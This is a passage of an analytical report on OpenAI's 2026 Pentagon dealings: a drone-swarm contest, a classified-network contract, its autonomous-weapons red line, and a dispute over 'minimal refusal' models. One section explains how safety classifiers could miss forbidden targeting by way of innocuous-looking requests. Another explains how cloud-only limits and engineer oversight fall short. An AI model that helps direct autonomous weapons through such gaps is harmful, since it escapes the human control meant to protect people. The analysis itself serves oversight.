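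If the reports are right, OpenAI was probably helping to build a weapons platform, in a small way, within ten months of Altman's saying that it would not do so in the foreseeable future. It is hard to call this unforeseen, because the Pentagon's own description of the contest included attacks. The Pentagon was running a prize contest that OpenAI was free to stay out of, so this was not the kind of emergency Altman had allowed for.

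OpenAI's limit also applied only to its own share of the work. Another company could supply software that chose targets without human involvement, and the lieutenant's order would still reach the drones through OpenAI's model. DIU also warned that the orchestrator might eventually have to run on equipment in the field with no connection to the cloud. That would make it much harder for OpenAI to notice a forbidden use or cut off the customer.

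### Google, Anthropic and xAI

Google had also entered the contest, and the Pentagon had accepted its submission, but Google withdrew on 11 February, two days before the report about OpenAI. The decision followed an ethics review, according to internal records and people briefed on the matter, both cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

Google pulled out of the drone-swarm contest even though it had deleted its written promise to avoid weapons work a year earlier. OpenAI's published rules banned weapons development, yet as far as anyone has reported, it stayed in. This is evidence against the view that written promises keep companies out of weapons work. A review by people who can reject a project may be worth more than a written policy, but outsiders can't count on one because they usually learn of it only through a leak.

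Anthropic submitted its own proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). At the time, it was demanding guarantees that the Pentagon wouldn't use its models for domestic surveillance or to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. The bid could be consistent with those demands, because a company can object to weapons that choose their own targets and still be willing to help a person give orders to drones. Whether Anthropic's proposal respected that distinction depends on which of the five steps the company offered to handle.

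Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI, which had just announced a merger, took the least cautious approach. The Decoder reports that they were working together on the entire project, with no limit like the one described for OpenAI. Musk had signed an open letter in 2015 warning about autonomous weapons. The companies' entry lends some support to Altman's later argument about less careful rivals. But they entered even though OpenAI was taking part, and the contest continued after Google left.

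Under the six-month timetable, the contest should have ended by about August 2026. On 19 November, the Pentagon announced that the program had "advanced" and that it would publish the results when the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). It named no winners. There seems to be no public information on whether OpenAI's partners were still competing, or whether a drone had ever attacked even a practice target on an order that OpenAI's technology had translated.

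## The classified-network agreement and its limits on weapons, February to December 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, two weeks after the first report of its part in the drone-swarm contest. The deal followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude was the first AI model used in the military's most sensitive work. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

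Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Trump's order. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a federal judge overturned the designation in August.

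### The red line and the contract clause

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, covering mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The one on weapons reads "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." OpenAI also published part of the contract, which has weaker wording. It allows the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". An amendment on 2 March tightened the terms on surveillance but did not change this clause.

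| Use of an OpenAI model | Red line | Contract clause |
|---|---|---|
| It picks targets for armed drones, which attack without anyone's approval, though Pentagon policy requires human control | Forbids | Forbids |
| It does the same where Pentagon policy doesn't require human control | Forbids | Allows |
| It passes on an officer's order for autonomous drones to attack any tank in an area | Probably forbids | Probably allows, because the officer gave the order |
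| It ranks possible targets, an officer chooses one and a pilot fires | Allows | Allows |

How far the clause falls short of the red line therefore depends on how often American rules require human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law bars the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Pentagon policy doesn't forbid them either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

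### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without manual control.

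The directive requires human judgment, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only where policy requires human control. Read strictly, the clause might never apply to a weapon that complies with the directive. OpenAI presumably takes "human control" to mean what the directive means by "human judgment". If so, the clause forbids only what the Pentagon already forbids, and adds little beyond a contractual right for OpenAI to complain.

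The directive imposes safeguards, though none requires a person to approve each target. The Pentagon must test these weapons under realistic conditions and review their legality. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended must stop or get further instructions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before the military fields them. Some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles don't need these approvals, and the deputy secretary can waive them for "urgent military need".

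The definitions also matter for the drone-swarm contest. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a type of tank doesn't. Drones ordered to destroy one column of tanks are therefore semi-autonomous, while drones ordered to destroy any tank that crosses a line are autonomous, even though a person gave the order. If OpenAI's technology translated the second kind of order, it would arguably be helping to direct autonomous weapons.

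### Testing OpenAI's safeguards

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reported that Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, publicly accused the company of accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing". OpenAI replied that the clause was only one of several protections, and said it was "confident" that the Pentagon could not use its models to power autonomous weapons.

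OpenAI says one of the protections is that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow the current versions even if it later relaxed them. Charles Bullock, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, objected that the Pentagon can change its policies whenever it wants, and that the published language doesn't bind it to the existing ones forever.

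Bullock seems to be right about weapons. The published text gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Other parts of the contract may be stricter, but OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing them. The 2023 directive already permits autonomous weapons, so holding the contract to that version would do little to protect the red line.

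The Pentagon may soon test this. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have publicly announced a new version.

OpenAI's promise of cloud-only deployment is a stronger protection. Its models run in data centers, and military users reach them over a network. Edge deployment would instead put a model on a device in the field, such as a drone. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment, which the agreement doesn't cover.

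This is mostly true for a drone near the front, which becomes useless if it depends on a distant model and an enemy jams its connection. But a weapon doesn't have to carry the model that chooses its targets. Suppose a model in a data center searches satellite images for radar stations and sends their coordinates to a missile battery, which fires automatically. The missiles need only enough software to reach the coordinates.

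CSIS argues that such software can "select and engage" targets, as the directive uses the phrase, wherever it runs, and wants the Pentagon to treat the software itself as a weapon system. On that view, OpenAI is wrong to claim that an autonomous weapon needs edge deployment. Cloud-only deployment rules out one important kind of autonomous weapon but leaves others possible.

A model can also take part in targeting while people still make the final decision. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". The Congressional Research Service noted that there was no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any other leading model within autonomous weapons. OpenAI's red line doesn't forbid help with targeting when people make the final decision, and its July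 2026 principles explicitly allow for it.

OpenAI also kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, the training and software meant to stop its models from doing forbidden things. The stack includes classifiers, programs that check requests and block those that seem to cross a red line. These could catch an officer openly asking the model to run an autonomous weapon. They would have more trouble with a request to list every vehicle in a set of images with its coordinates, because an analyst might use the list to count trucks, or another program might pass it straight to a missile battery.

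NSPM-11 could weaken this protection too. It calls for contracts that prevent suppliers from "disabling or degrading mission-critical systems" without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, which many saw as a response to Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz. If OpenAI tightened a classifier during a war and its model began refusing requests, officials could say the company had degraded the system. Whether the memorandum has changed OpenAI's agreement is unclear.

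As its remaining protection, OpenAI promised to keep engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". Here the phrase means that these employees help the government use the models and work on making them safer, whereas in debates about weapons it usually means that a person approves each attack.

A contract amendment dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit and reported in September, describes the engineers' work in more detail. OpenAI can send them to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that direct US military operations, to help government employees install and use its system. Engineers this close to operations might well notice a forbidden use, and OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a violation. But the published terms don't give the engineers the power to stop an attack.

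The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain what they can do, but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it had received from Google's and xAI's deals. The government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, however, so this doesn't show that OpenAI negotiated better oversight.

### Altman's statements in 2026

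At Vanderbilt, Altman had said what he thought most of the world wanted, but in an interview with The Indian Express, reported by NDTV, he gave his own view: "I don't think AI systems should be used to make warfighting decisions." He thought they weren't sophisticated or reliable enough for that, though they could help analyze large intelligence reports.

This statement was firmer than the one at Vanderbilt, but it was not a promise to stay out of autonomous weapons permanently, because the reason he gave could stop applying as models improve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made no such promise either when he refused the Pentagon for a similar reason. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current models were not reliable enough to power them.

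On 26 February, the evening before OpenAI's deal, Altman adopted Anthropic's two red lines in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. The statement sounds like a principle and has no exception for a world that "could get really weird".

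But the contract Altman proposed in the same memo had narrower limits. It would allow everything except uses that were "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and his examples included "autonomous offensive weapons". The word "offensive" means the exclusion wouldn't cover a gun that automatically shoots down incoming drones. The reference to the cloud also makes the limit partly technical, whereas an objection to autonomous weapons on principle shouldn't depend on where the model runs.

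Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter that week in support of Anthropic's refusal. Some ChatGPT users began a campaign to switch to Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. On 28 February, Altman took questions on X and conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". Kahn reports that Altman defended the deal as an attempt to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry, and called Anthropic's designation "a very bad decision". Protesters displayed mock killer robots in front of Capitol Hill on 6 March.

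At a meeting on 3 March, Altman told staff that OpenAI doesn't "get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of its technology, according to a person familiar with the meeting cited in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. He said employees might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that."

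This doesn't flatly contradict the promise to keep staff in the loop. An engineer can have no say in whether to bomb Iran and still object if the Pentagon lets an OpenAI model direct the bombing by itself. The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because how much freedom to give a weapon is also an operational decision, and the red line concerns exactly that decision. If the Pentagon considered a system lawful and an OpenAI engineer thought it crossed the line, Altman's remark suggests that the engineer would struggle to win the argument.

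### The dispute over refusals

A document from The Intercept's lawsuit suggested that the Pentagon had wanted a model that would rarely refuse requests. The document, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, described "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both parties signed on 6 February 2026 indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the expanded version.

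The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised to provide the correct one later.

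OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI. Bliss's statement, unlike Evans's, leaves open whether an earlier contract contained it. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the final text. The contract update of 27 February has a section on Mission Models under the same heading, but everything below the heading is blacked out.

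The denials may well be true, since government offices do release the wrong papers. But Evans's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. A military targeting team would have little use for a model that refuses to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, as the ordinary ChatGPT did when The Intercept asked it.

Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards". That slightly overstates the case, because a model could help soldiers with lawful requests that it would refuse from the public and still refuse to direct an autonomous weapon. But a low refusal rate would be a poor target for a contract, since refusals at the red line would count as failures, just as needless refusals would.

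### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon has since widened its choice of suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies to use AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The release says the models would "augment warfighter decision-making" and mentions no limits on weapons. It also says the department wants to avoid depending on any one supplier. If OpenAI's model refuses an officer's request, the officer may therefore be able to try another company's model.

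In her letter that July, Warren asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February and whether the Pentagon used AI at any stage of target selection. She wrote that the Pentagon had given Congress and the public no meaningful information about the contractual safeguards. House lawmakers have also proposed requiring the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports decisions to use force, including "target development", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such guidelines would cover software in a data center as well as on a drone.

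OpenAI's ordinary military business has grown too. On 31 August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). On 2 November the company announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll as senior counselor for national security modernization, advising governments and companies on how to use AI. Driscoll had stepped down as Army secretary two months earlier after reported clashes with Hegseth.

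Driscoll described the job as "cutting through paperwork" and making sense of information. In the Army he had promoted cheap battlefield drones and fewer rules for the companies that build them. He had also praised Ukraine's Delta software to the Senate for connecting "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform", CSIS reports. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that the appointment continued OpenAI's practice of hiring senior officials to win government business and could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. The appointment is weak evidence that OpenAI plans to work on weapons, but it gives the company an adviser who knows that market well.

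An internal Pentagon memo has set near-term deadlines for setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2 December 2026). OpenAI has no publicly reported role in the command.
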